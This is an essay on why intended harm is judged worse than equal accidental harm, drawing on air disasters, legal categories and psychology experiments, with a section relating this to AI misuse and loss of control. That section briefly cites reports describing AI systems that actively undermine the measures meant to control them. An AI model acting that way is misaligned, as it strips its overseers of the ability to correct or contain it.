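# Why harm from a hostile agent feels worse than equal accidental harm, and what this means for judging AI risks

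## What it means to compare an attack with an equal accident

People usually react more strongly to harm that someone inflicts on purpose than to harm of equal size and probability from an accident, a technical failure or nature. This difference can be called the intent gap. Psychologists have measured it in experiments, and economists have looked for it in what people will pay for safety and in what governments spend. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) policy because governments worry both that a rival will use AI as a weapon and that the people running AI systems will lose control of them.

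Two air disasters, one an attack and the other an accident, killed nearly the same number of people. On 21 December 1988 a bomb in the forward cargo hold destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. It killed 270 people, all 259 on board and 11 on the ground, according to the CIA's *Terrorist Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103*. On 12 November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587 crashed into a residential part of Queens, New York, shortly after take-off, killing 265 people, all 260 on board and 5 on the ground. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *American Airlines Flight 587, N14053*, investigators concluded that the aircraft met the wake of a jet ahead of it, the first officer responded with "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs", and the tail fin broke off.

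For some hours after Flight 587 crashed, nobody knew whether it was an attack or an accident. It was two months after September 11, and the mayor closed the city's three airports and its bridges and tunnels, as Democracy Now! (2001) reported in *A Plane Crashes in Queens*. The death toll was the same either way, but when the signs pointed to an accident by the next day, the Los Angeles Times, in *Twinge of Relief Cuts Tragedy's Dull Ache*, found many New Yorkers "visibly relieved". One social worker was "so happy" to hear that it probably wasn't terrorism, and admitted that this sounded terrible. An office manager said that an accidental crash is now "only an accident".

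Institutions made the same distinction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, kept the Flight 587 case. The FBI would have taken over if the crash had been an attack, as The Vindicator pointed out in its editorial *'Tragedy,' not 'terrorism,' should have come to mind*. The Lockerbie case is still before the courts. US prosecutors accuse a former Libyan intelligence official of making the bomb. The judge was aiming to start jury selection on 19 January 2027, 38 years after the explosion, ABC News (2026) reported in *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man*.

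People react very differently to an attack and an accident with nearly the same losses, partly because an attack suggests that more harm is coming. In November 2001, a second attack would have suggested that a third was coming, so some of the relief in New York was about the following weeks. That was a sensible reaction to probability. The harder question is whether any of the difference remains when the risk of further harm is the same.

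### Intended, reckless, negligent, accidental and natural harm

Suppose ten people die after breathing toxic gas. If a saboteur opened the valve of a storage tank because he wanted them dead, the harm was intended. If the plant's manager knew the valve was corroding and kept the tank in service to finish an order, the harm was reckless. If the manager didn't know about the corrosion but would have found it through the inspections any careful manager carries out, the harm was negligent. If a well-inspected valve failed because of a flaw no inspection could have found, the harm was accidental in the narrow sense. If the gas came from a volcano, the harm was natural.

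The distinctions among the human cases follow the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes. Under the Code, a person acts purposely when the result is his "conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk. LawShelf, a provider of law courses, gives the example of a woman who bombs an airliner to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly. A terrorist who kills strangers to frighten a government, by contrast, wants their deaths as a means to that end.

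The *DHS Risk Lexicon* (US Department of Homeland Security [DHS], 2010) classifies harm differently. It defines an intentional hazard as a source of harm "created by a deliberate action or a planned course of action". By this definition, all hundred deaths on the airliner come from an intentional hazard, because the test applies to the act and not to each result. It defines an accidental hazard as one that arises from "negligence, error, or unintended failure". The manager who knew about the valve and took the risk doesn't clearly fit either definition.

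A coarser division, into intentional and accidental harm, is enough for comparing attacks with accidents. Intentional harm is damage that an agent foresaw and wanted, either as an end or as a means. Accidental harm is damage that nobody wanted, whether it came from recklessness, negligence or technical failure. The case of the ninety-eight passengers doesn't fit clearly into either category, which is a reason to prefer test cases where the attacker plainly wants the damage.

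Flight 587 counts as an accident on this division because nobody involved wanted the aircraft to come down, though one could still argue that there was negligence. According to the FAA, it and aircraft manufacturers wrote jointly to American Airlines in 1997 to object that the airline's pilot training put too much emphasis on the rudder. The airline replied that it taught pilots to use the rudder smoothly, and only after other controls had failed. The NTSB also concluded that the sensitive design of the rudder system contributed to the crash.

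### Four differences in one comparison

"Enemy attack versus accident" sounds like a single contrast. It can change four things:

- whether anyone meant the harm
- whether a person or nature caused it
- whether the cause belongs to a rival group or to one's own side
- whether the cause can adapt

An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes defences and changes target or method in response, which a tornado cannot do. According to DHS, an attacker who meets a strong defence may wait, pick another target, bring more resources or change the plan.

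Official definitions often combine these properties. DHS defines "adaptive risk" as threats that humans cause intentionally, which ties adaptation to intent. *Analyzing Hazards*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), reserves "human-caused hazard" for deliberate acts and puts industrial accidents under "technological hazard", so a crash that results from a pilot's foot movements would not count as human-caused.

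In practice the four properties come apart:

| Event | Did anyone mean the harm? | Person or nature? | Rival or own side? | Can the cause adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign agents bomb an airliner | Yes | Person | Rival | Yes |
| A pilot's error brings down an airliner | No | Person | Own side | No |
| An employee sabotages his own factory | Yes | Person | Own side | Yes |
| A reactor accident in a rival country spreads fallout | No | Person | Rival | No |
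| An enemy's old minefield kills people after a war | Yes, years earlier | Person | Rival | No |
| Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug | No | Nature | Neither | Yes |

The bombing differs from the pilot's error in three of the four columns and from an earthquake in all four. So when people fear the bombing more, we cannot tell from the comparison alone whether they are responding to malice, to foreigners or to the prospect that the bombers will learn from their mistakes.

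To separate the causes, a researcher needs pairs of cases that differ in fewer ways. To isolate intent, the researcher could compare an employee who wrecked a machine on purpose and is now in prison with a colleague who wrecked the same machine by mistake and has since retired. Neither can do it again, and both were on the same side. To isolate rivalry, the researcher could keep the reactor accident the same and change only the country.

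Adaptation is a good reason for extra caution, since a defence that works today may fail tomorrow, but a threat can adapt without malice. DHS classes natural hazards as "non-adaptive", meaning that their characteristics do not change in response to protective measures. This is true of earthquakes, but bacteria do change in response to such measures.

### Why damage and probability have to be equal

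DHS defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, "as determined by its likelihood and the associated consequences". A fair test of the intent gap must compare an attack and an accident that match on both. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 500 chance each year of killing 300 people, and an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the same number. Someone who spends twice as much on preventing the attack has shown no special sensitivity to intent, because the attack is twice the risk.

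Holding both constant is easy in a laboratory, where a psychologist can write two versions of a story and change only the motive. Real events are harder to match, starting with the damage. DHS separates direct consequences, such as deaths and wrecked property, from indirect ones, such as new laws, falling property values and effects on the stock market, and warns that the indirect ones may be larger and last longer. Two events with the same death toll can therefore differ considerably in total damage. The day after Flight 587 crashed, the Los Angeles Times found department stores packed with shoppers, who might well have stayed away if the crash had been confirmed as an attack.

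A comparison has to specify which kind of damage it holds equal. If an attack costs more mainly because people react to it more strongly, counting the extra cost as damage is circular, because it makes the reaction look justified by its own effects. The extra cost is still a real loss to a shopkeeper or a finance minister, but it is not independent proof that the reaction was proportionate.

Probability is even harder to compare. For natural hazards, analysts can start from the frequency of past events. For attacks, they usually multiply the chance that someone tries by the chance that the attempt succeeds. DHS gives an example in which guards fail to stop an attack 10 per cent of the time and security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time, so an attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent, and it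 doesn't include how often anyone will try. DHS adds that when an event involves human choice, its probability may depend on its consequences. For example, an attacker may pick a target because the damage there would be great.

The same problem affects estimates of what would happen without protection. DHS considers these estimates reasonable for natural hazards but calls them "a poor approximation" for terrorism, because they leave out how intelligent adversaries would respond if protection were removed. Comparing real security and safety budgets requires estimates of this kind, and errors in them can look like an intent gap or hide one.

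### How modest distortions multiply

The weight that a person or a government puts on a threat can be broken into three factors:

weight = perceived probability × perceived damage × value set on preventing each unit of damage

When someone gives an attack more weight than an accident, the ratio of the two weights is the product of three ratios, one for each factor. These ratios show where the two reactions differ, even if nobody does the calculation consciously.

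Here is an example with invented numbers. An attack and an accident each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, and each would kill 200 people. An official judges the accident correctly and values preventing each death at $10 million. The weight on the accident is 0.001 × 200 × $10 million, or $2 million a year. The same official thinks the attack 1.4 times as likely as it is, pictures 300 deaths instead of 200, and would pay twice as much to prevent a death at an enemy's hands. The weight on the attack is 0.0014 × 300 × $20 million, or $8.4 million a year. The ratio is

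1.4 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.2

None of the three factors seems implausible. Researchers who asked people only about the odds would find an overestimate of 40 per cent, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Yet people would consider a precaution that cost $4 million a year and removed the threat entirely a bargain against the attack but a waste against the accident, even though the two threats are equally likely and equally deadly.

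The factors also call for different kinds of correction. Probability and damage are matters of fact, and the official is wrong about both. The error about damage is called harm magnification, which means judging the same damage to be larger because someone caused it on purpose. *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, in Scientific American, describes this tendency. Correcting the odds alone would lower the ratio from 4.2 to 3, and correcting the damage estimate alone would lower it to 2.8. Correcting both would leave a ratio of 2, which reflects what the official values. Judging that remaining factor requires an argument about whether a death by malice is worth more to prevent, because statistics cannot settle that question.

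The formula is a simplification. It gives the second hundred deaths the same weight as the first hundred, and it treats the factors as independent, though they may well be related. An angry person, for example, may raise all three at once. Someone who would pay double to prevent a death in an attack may also be implicitly accounting for the attacks that could follow, in which case part of the third factor is a belief about probability.

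### AI misuse and loss of control

AI misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system as a tool or weapon, for instance to break into computer networks or help build a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside the control of the people responsible for them, in ways those people did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, makes much the same division. It puts cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under "malicious use", and loss of control under "malfunctions".

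The second definition is broader than some. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) limits "loss of control" to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition. They propose three grades: "deviation", which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The second definition covers all three, so it matters which grade someone has in mind. Comparing a rival's engineered pandemic with a chatbot that ignores an instruction is mostly comparing amounts of harm, and the same is true of comparing human extinction from loss of control with a rival's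 email fraud.

It is also unclear whether loss of control counts as an accident, because the Singapore Consensus includes scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them.

Officials have to weigh misuse against loss of control because a precaution against one can increase the risk of the other. Spending months testing whether a system stays under control may let a rival pull ahead, and deploying early to stay ahead leaves less time for testing. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey that asked national security professionals how they weigh risks such as losing control of advanced AI against the "strategic imperative" of deploying it.

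## Why the same damage looks larger when it was intended

An official who pictures 300 deaths from an attack but 200 from an equally deadly accident has magnified the attack's harm. Psychologists have looked for this error in ordinary people since at least 1990, when Darley and Huff published *Heightened damage assessment as a result of the intentionality of the damage-causing act*. They found that people judge property damage to be more expensive when someone caused it on purpose, according to the summary in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020).

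Darley and Huff suggested an explanation that would make the higher damage estimates less of an error. Deliberate harm may do "symbolic" damage to the victim as well as physical damage. Suppose a neighbour breaks a window. The glass costs the same whether he threw a stone at it or slipped with a ladder, but after the stone the household also knows that somebody next door wishes them ill. People who include that injury in their estimate are counting more than the cost of the glass. Later experiments therefore had to test whether the extra damage is real or imagined.

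### Electric shocks that hurt more

Intent can change the damage itself, if pain counts as damage. For *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (2008), Gray and Wegner gave electric shocks to 48 people. They excluded four who had become suspicious and one who hadn't followed instructions, and analysed the results for the other 43. Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and then went to a separate room. The shocks lasted a millisecond, and the experimenters set each person's voltage at a level he or she found "very uncomfortable". Participants rated their discomfort on a seven-point scale.

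On the key trials, the screen showed two possible tasks, taking a shock or comparing the pitch of some tones, and the partner next door chose between them. In one group, the partner chose the shock and the participant got it. In the other group, the partner chose the tones, but the participant still got a shock. The experimenters had told this group that the computer swapped the choices without the partner knowing, so the partner had apparently tried to spare them. All participants saw both the partner's choice and the real task in advance, which rules out surprise as an explanation.

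People who thought the partner had chosen the shock rated it 3.62 on average, against 3.00 in the other group, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The groups had not differed during two practice rounds, before the partner had any say. The gap arose because people got used to the unintended shocks, as they usually do with repeated pain, while the intended shocks went on hurting as much as before.

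The result comes from only 43 people and just clears the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.03), so the true size of the effect could be quite different. The study also compared malice with kindness, because the partner in the unintended group had picked the harmless task. The partner's goodwill may have soothed that group, and malice may have had no effect. A third group whose task was picked by chance would have helped to settle this.

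*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* does include a neutral condition, although the paper concerns onlookers' judgments and a very different kind of harm. Black and White participants gave an average harm rating of 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 in the control condition and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Bad intentions therefore raised perceived harm about twice as much as good intentions lowered it.

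If Gray and Wegner's result holds, part of the intent gap is justified. Victims who know that someone meant the harm may suffer more, and onlookers are right to allow for that. This justification applies only when the victim knows the harm was intended.

### The chief executive and the river

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Princeton University psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske studied harm whose victims didn't know it was intended. In the first experiment, 80 people read about a company that shared its profits with its employees. The chief executive made a poor investment, and the employees lost part of their pay. In one version, he had made an honest mistake. In the other, he secretly wanted them to lose money because he thought it would make them work harder.

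Both versions described the same losses, such as worry about debts, postponed family holidays and lower credit ratings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's article *Budgets and Biases*, the employees in the story knew nothing about the bad investment or any malice behind it, so they could not have felt the sting that Gray and Wegner measured. Scientific American reported that readers who thought the chief executive had caused the losses on purpose still rated the harm 39 per cent higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

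The 39 per cent higher rating doesn't mean that people saw 39 per cent more damage, because a rating scale has no units. The story also said little about the employees' lives, so readers could imagine the rest as they liked.

The next task used dollars and had a correct answer. Participants read about farmers who lost their crops when a river dried up. They then saw seven costs in quick succession, including $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total, which was $2,862. According to Scientific American, this experiment had 55 participants.

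| What participants read | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent cause | $2,753 | $109 too low (4 per cent) |
| A man diverted the river on purpose | $5,120 | $2,258 too high (79 per cent) |

So almost all of the error came from people overestimating the deliberate damage. In the three-factor formula for how much weight a threat gets, the ratio for perceived damage was about 1.9, compared with 1.5 in the invented example.

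Published accounts differ on what caused the drought in the unintentional version. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. *Budgets and Biases* describes a lack of rain, and so does *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research. The post adds that one of the paper's analyses couldn't be done for this task because nobody had caused the drought, so lack of rain is probably right. If so, the two versions of the river task differed in both intent and whether a person was involved, and some of the $2,258 could be a response to human involvement rather than intent. The chief executive task avoids this problem because the same man lost the same money in both versions, but it has no correct answer.

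### What cash and a separate box rule out

A person who writes down $5,120 may believe the figure, in which case he has misjudged the damage. Or he may know it is too high and choose it to express what he thinks of the landowner, because it is the only number he can control. An observer can't tell which from the figure alone.

Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy to test whether they were inflating the total on purpose to condemn the landowner or had misjudged it. People who were inflating it on purpose would lose money by doing so and should stop, but people who had misjudged it couldn't correct it, however much they wanted the money. Participants still overestimated the total when they were paid for accuracy. This is good evidence that the overestimate isn't purely a protest, although a small payment might not outweigh a strong wish to condemn.

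The other check tested whether people were inflating the sum to punish the landowner. Courts distinguish compensatory damages, which restore what the victim lost, from punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer. Someone with only one box to write in may add the punishment to the loss, so the experimenters provided two, one for the sum of the costs on the screen and one for punitive damages. People still overestimated the sum, according to *Intent to Harm*, a press release on the study from the Association for Psychological Science.

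This matters for courts because they often consider compensation and punitive damages together. Suppose a court sets punitive damages at twice the compensation. With the correct figure for the farmers' losses, the landowner pays $2,862 in compensation and $5,724 in punitive damages, or $8,586 in all. With the inflated figure, he pays $5,120 and $10,240, or $15,360 in all. The court has already punished him openly for his intent, and its mistake about the damage unintentionally adds another $6,774.

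Neither check excludes a more charitable explanation. The costs went by quickly, and few people could have added them exactly. Participants who remembered the numbers only vaguely might have guessed from general knowledge, and it is reasonable to think that a saboteur usually does more damage than a dry spell. Paying for accuracy would, if anything, encourage such guesses. However, the average estimate from people who read about the innocent cause was within 4 per cent of the right answer, which suggests that they took in most of the information and that guessing is unlikely to have added 79 per cent. This evidence isn't conclusive, because large individual errors can cancel out and leave an accurate average. A better test would be to give people the list in writing and as much time as they wanted. If the gap vanished, the effect would require vague memory and should appear mainly where damage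 figures are uncertain.

### From blame to bigger numbers

The two psychologists propose that people who learn of a deliberate harm want to hold someone responsible, and exaggerate the damage to build a case against that person. In the 2013 studies they measured this wish, called blame motivation, by combining the desire to blame, to condemn morally and to punish. Intent raised blame motivation, and once the analysis accounted for it, intent made no further difference to the harm estimates, a pattern statisticians call full mediation.

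The account fits the two-box result fairly well. If people inflated the loss only because they had nowhere else to record the punishment, a second box would have stopped them. Someone building a case against the offender still needs the damage to look serious when there is a second box, because the damage justifies the punishment.

The measure of motivation was weak, though. It relied on asking people how much someone deserves blame, and a reader may agree that a medieval poisoner was very blameworthy without wanting to do anything about it. Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, therefore borrowed methods from animal research. Experimenters can't ask a rat how much it wants something, so they offer it alternatives and see what it picks, or make it work and measure how long it keeps going.

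Ames and Fiske did much the same with people:

1. A preliminary experiment repeated the basic finding, that people see more damage when someone meant it, and ruled out an alternative explanation of the earlier results.
2. The next experiment offered a free choice. Participants could spend their time blaming, condemning and punishing the person in the story, or they could do other tasks that were also appealing. Those who had read about an intended harm were more likely to choose blaming. A cool verdict wouldn't produce this difference, because nobody had to deliver the verdict at all.
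3. The last experiment measured persistence, using the effort people put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept it up. These are separate signs of the same desire, so it is harder to put the result down to a quirk of one measure.

These experiments make it much more plausible that intent creates a real desire to blame. They provide less evidence that this desire inflates damage estimates. The evidence for that is mainly the mediation analysis, which relies on a correlation between the desire and the estimates. The experimenters measured both at about the same time. To test the effect directly, someone would have to change how much people want to blame while keeping the intent the same. They could, for instance, tell half the participants that a court has already punished the landowner, then see whether that half gives lower damage estimates.

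### How intent and outcome enter moral judgment

Damage and blame are hard to separate because greater damage also increases blame. In the best-known model of this, which the psychologist Fiery Cushman set out in 2008, people judge how wrong an act was from what the agent believed would happen and what she wanted to happen. They judge blame and punishment from those same beliefs and desires plus the harm she actually caused.

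Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, describes one of Cushman's test cases. Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class, next to a partner. Cushman varied three facts independently: whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought the welding would do it, and whether the partner got burnt. Beliefs and desires both affected how wrong people thought the act was, while the outcome made almost no difference. The outcome did affect blame. In the simplest cases, where belief and desire go together, the pattern looks like this:

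| Jenny's mental state | Outcome | How wrong? | How much blame and punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants and expects to burn her partner | Partner burnt | Very wrong | Most |
| Wants and expects to burn her partner | No harm | About as wrong | Less |
| Neither wants nor expects it | Partner burnt | Hardly wrong | Some |
| Neither wants nor expects it | No harm | Not wrong | None |

The other versions separate wanting harm from expecting it. If Jenny expects the welding to burn her partner and goes ahead without wanting it to, she is like the airline bomber who foresaw the deaths of ninety-eight passengers but did not want them.

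Children seem to acquire the two kinds of judgment at different ages, which gives the model some support. In *Mental states*, a review of this research, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that children begin to consider intent at about four or five when judging wrongness, but continue to judge punishment by the outcome until about seven.

Some psychologists think the model overlooks negligence. When an accident turns out badly, people may conclude that the person should have been more careful. The outcome would then affect their judgment by changing what they infer about the person's state of mind. Kneer and Machery (2019), whose work the review describes, found both this indirect effect and a direct one. People inferred more carelessness when the harm was severe, and they wanted stiffer penalties even after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness.

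In Cushman's experiments, the story fixed the damage by stating whether the partner got burnt. But harm magnification means that intent can change how much damage people see. Intent would then affect blame twice, once directly and once by making the damage look larger.

The model also suggests a weakness in the 2013 mediation result. If perceived damage increases blame, then people who saw more damage in the deliberate version should have blamed the chief executive more for that reason. Intent would raise perceived damage, which would then raise blame, whereas Ames and Fiske propose that intent raises blame, which then raises perceived damage. Either order would produce a correlation between blame and perceived damage. The 2015 experiments don't fully resolve this, since someone who sees a bigger injury may also work harder at blaming.

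### Judges, attorneys and laypeople

Legal training might reduce the problem, since criminal lawyers have to separate what happened from what the defendant meant. Baez and colleagues compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training, all from Colombia and Argentina. The judges had worked in criminal law for 19 years on average, and the attorneys for 13.

Each participant read 24 short stories in which one person damaged another's property, injured someone or killed someone. The harm was deliberate in 12 stories and accidental in the other 12. The researchers swapped the two versions of each story between participants, so the damage was equal overall. Participants rated how wrong the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how harmful it was, each on a nine-point scale.

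Judges, attorneys and laypeople all rated deliberate harm as more severe than accidental harm. Judges and attorneys agreed with laypeople about the deliberate cases but rated the accidental ones as less harmful, so the gap between the two was wider for them than for laypeople.

Baez and colleagues interpret this more favourably, describing the experts as less biased about accidents because they punished accidents less and gave them lower harm ratings. That is reasonable for punishment, since the law generally punishes accidents less or not at all, but much less convincing for harm. A death is the same damage whether it was intended or accidental, so if the question is only about the damage, the two ratings should be equal. The experts' ratings differed more than the laypeople's.

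The experts may have understood the question differently. It asked how harmful the *action* was, and a lawyer might reasonably include the victim's distress, which the law often recognises as a separate loss. Baez and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that legal training may teach people to notice the symbolic damage that Darley and Huff described. This would make the experts' ratings more defensible, but we then couldn't use the study to learn how well judges assess the physical damage.

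Expertise did help with another bias. Half of the participants read gruesome descriptions of the injuries, and the other half read plain ones. The gruesome language made laypeople judge the acts as morally worse but had no such effect on judges or attorneys, so the experts were not simply careless or emotional readers. Years of experience made no detectable difference among the experts, which suggests that lawyers differ from laypeople because of their training, their role, or who chooses the profession.

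The experts' leniency towards accidents agrees with some other research. Kupfer and colleagues report in their review that people busy with a second mental task can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but they judge the accident more harshly. Excusing an accident seems to take effort, so tired or hurried people may also judge accidents more harshly, which would narrow the intent gap in their moral judgments. However, among the 86 participants in the lawyers' study who took tests of mental control, such as working memory and inhibition, those with higher scores gave accidents higher harm ratings, which doesn't fit this explanation.

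### Are people really rating the damage?

The best recent confirmation that intent raises harm ratings comes from *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations* (Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur, 2020), a study designed to test whether intent matters less for disgusting acts than for harmful ones. The researchers registered their methods and predictions in advance, recruited 252 Americans online and kept the 237 who passed attention checks. Participants read 14 stories, each in a deliberate or an accidental version.

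In one story, Jason bakes a birthday cake with bits of glass in the flour. In the deliberate version he sees the glass and bakes the cake anyway, and in the accidental one he doesn't see it. Ten guests eat the cake either way. Across all the stories, people rated the deliberate acts 3.47 for harm on a scale from 0 to 6, and the accidental ones 2.14. This large gap appeared in a bigger sample than either of the 2013 tasks described above. Jason doesn't clearly *want* to hurt anyone, so knowingly taking a risk may be enough to produce the gap.

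But the same study gives a reason to distrust such ratings. In another version of the story the flour contains insects, and Kupfer and colleagues also asked how "grossed out" people felt. Averaged over all the stories, deliberate acts scored 3.44 and accidental ones 2.26, which the researchers hadn't expected. Insects in a cake are no more disgusting because the baker noticed them, so people's disapproval of the baker was probably affecting all their answers. Their harm ratings could reflect the same disapproval, especially since the question was how harmful Jason's *behaviour* was. Baking with glass you have seen is arguably more dangerous behaviour, even if the guests' injuries are the same. A question about how badly the guests were hurt would have been a better measure of the damage.

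People sometimes seem to change their view of the victim as well as the culprit. Scientific American describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania in which participants read about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cuts off her food supply. Those who read that the nurse did it intentionally credited Ann with more mental abilities than those who read that it was unintentional. In related experiments, people saw more of a mind even in a robot or a corpse if someone had victimised it.

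This blurs the line between two of the rival explanations. People may infer damage that the story doesn't mention, but the nurse's motive is no evidence of how much Ann can feel. If people infer that Ann is more sensitive because they want to condemn the nurse, then the unseen damage is a product of blame motivation and not an alternative explanation.

The later studies of Jason, the lawyers' stories and cultural appropriation all support the general finding, but they use rating scales, and none repeats the river task. The evidence that people get a sum wrong with money at stake still comes mainly from Ames and Fiske's experiments. I expect the effect of intent on harm ratings to survive further tests, but I am much less confident that the near doubling of the dollar estimate applies elsewhere.

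### Does intent matter everywhere?

Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared moral judgments in ten societies, eight small-scale and two Western. According to a summary by Kupfer and colleagues (2020), people in nine of the ten judged intentional harms such as theft to be more wrong than accidental ones. In all ten, intent made little or no difference to how people judged breaking a food taboo.

The size of the effect varied, with people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine giving more weight to mental states than people in the eight small-scale societies, where dense ties of kinship shape much of social life. In their 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues suggest a practical reason for this, which is that people gain less from working out a neighbour's motives when they can't easily choose whom they deal with. Some Pacific societies also hold that nobody can really know what another person is thinking,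 and anthropologists report that disputes there focus more on what someone did and its consequences.

The food taboo result may partly reflect the choice of stories. When Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur closely matched disgusting and harmful acts, as with the insects and the glass, intent mattered equally for both. Their participants were all American, though, so this doesn't show how people in the small-scale societies would have judged matched stories. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on blame, concludes that people across cultures assign more blame for intentional violations than for unintentional ones, even when the unintentional ones have severe consequences.

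All of this evidence concerns judgments of wrongness and blame. People in a society could care a great deal about whether a theft was deliberate and still estimate the loss accurately. The evidence on how intent affects estimates of damage comes from far fewer places, chiefly the United States, Colombia and Argentina.

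## How people decide that a harm was meant, and why rivals are suspected first

In most of these experiments, the story told readers whether the harm was deliberate. Outside the laboratory, people usually see the damage first and have to work out whether anyone intended it, as New Yorkers did in the hours after Flight 587 crashed. The intent gap appears only if they conclude that someone did. People are also more likely to call an outcome intentional when it is bad, so their judgment of the harm can affect their judgment of intent, as well as the reverse.

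### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. Of those who read this version, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

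The other version replaced "harm" with "help". The chairman was just as indifferent and foresaw the result just as clearly, but 77 per cent of the people who read this version said he had not helped the environment intentionally. Psychologists call this asymmetry the Knobe effect.

A military version, with 42 people, gave much the same result. In it, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top. When the order sent the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of it, 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful characters 4.8 out of 6 for blame but the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise.

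The chairman didn't want to cause the harm, just as the airline bomber didn't want to kill the other ninety-eight passengers. Most of Knobe's participants evidently count harm as intentional if the person foresaw it and didn't care. So when people say that a rival did something "intentionally", they may mean only that the rival knew what would happen and went ahead.

The wording of the story may explain part of the result. Lymer and Blomberg (2019), in *Experimental Philosophy, Ethnomethodology, and Intentional Action*, object that Knobe interpreted an abstract summary of the story that differs significantly from the story itself. In the summary, the chairman doesn't care about a side effect, but in the story, a colleague tells him about the harm and he dismisses it out loud. Someone who dismisses a warning has arguably made a decision about the harm, while someone who ignores a beneficial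 side effect hasn't made a decision about it.

### Civilian deaths as a side effect

In *Inferring Intentions from Consequences*, Chu, Holmes and Traven (2020) studied the question in the context of war with two survey experiments. According to the paper's online appendix, 328 people took part in a university survey and 783 in one on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

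Participants read about Alex, an American commander in Iraq who finds an insurgent weapons facility. In one version, Alex's team concludes that destroying the facility will also kill about 15 civilians the insurgents are holding captive. In another, the team concludes that destroying it will save them. In both, Alex says he knows this but doesn't care, and just wants to get rid of the weapons. Other versions raised the number of captives to 150 or replaced them with a UNESCO heritage site, which the operation destroyed or protected.

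In the online survey, about 79 per cent of those who read about a bad side effect called it intentional, compared with 36 per cent of those who read about a good one. On a six-point scale that combined each answer with how strongly people held it, the average was about 4.7 for the bad side effect and 3.0 for the good one. The difference is roughly one standard deviation, which is large for a survey experiment. The same effect appeared in the university survey, both for civilians and for heritage sites.

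People who judged the operation more immoral also tended to judge its side effects more intentional. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that moral intuitions drive the effect, although a correlation can't show which judgment came first.

These experiments don't test whether people suspect rivals more, because Alex is an American officer in every version and most respondents identified with one of the two main American parties. If anything, they show that people call a harm intentional even when their own side did it, provided the officer admits he knew and didn't care.

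### Is it anger or blame?

One explanation for the Knobe effect is that a callous chairman makes people angry, and anger makes them see intent. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017) reviewed earlier studies and found mixed evidence. In one study, people who reported stronger feelings about the harm also rated it as more intentional. But patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion still show the Knobe effect, and so do people with psychopathic traits. These findings don't rule out the anger explanation, because both groups can still get angry, often more than other people.

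Díaz and colleagues therefore tested anger directly in three studies:

1. They measured how prone 141 people were to anger. Among those who read the harmful version of the chairman story, the more anger-prone rated the harm as slightly *less* intentional.
2. They asked 238 people to write either about something that had made them extremely angry or about a trip to the grocery shop. The gap between the harmful and helpful versions was almost the same in both groups, at 16 and 17 points. However, the typical rating of the harmful version was already at the top of the scale, so anger could hardly have raised it.
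3. They fixed this problem with 215 people and more sympathetic characters, such as a city planner who fights pollution knowing that his plan will increase joblessness. Ratings now had room to rise, but people whom the researchers had made angry gave much the same ratings as people in an amused or neutral mood.

The anger in these studies was mild and had nothing to do with the chairman. In the second study, the typical participant in the angry group reported a level of 1 on a scale from 0 to 8 by the end of the survey. Remembering an old quarrel is very different from learning that a hostile country has just killed one's neighbours, so these studies don't show what effect strong anger at the culprit would have.

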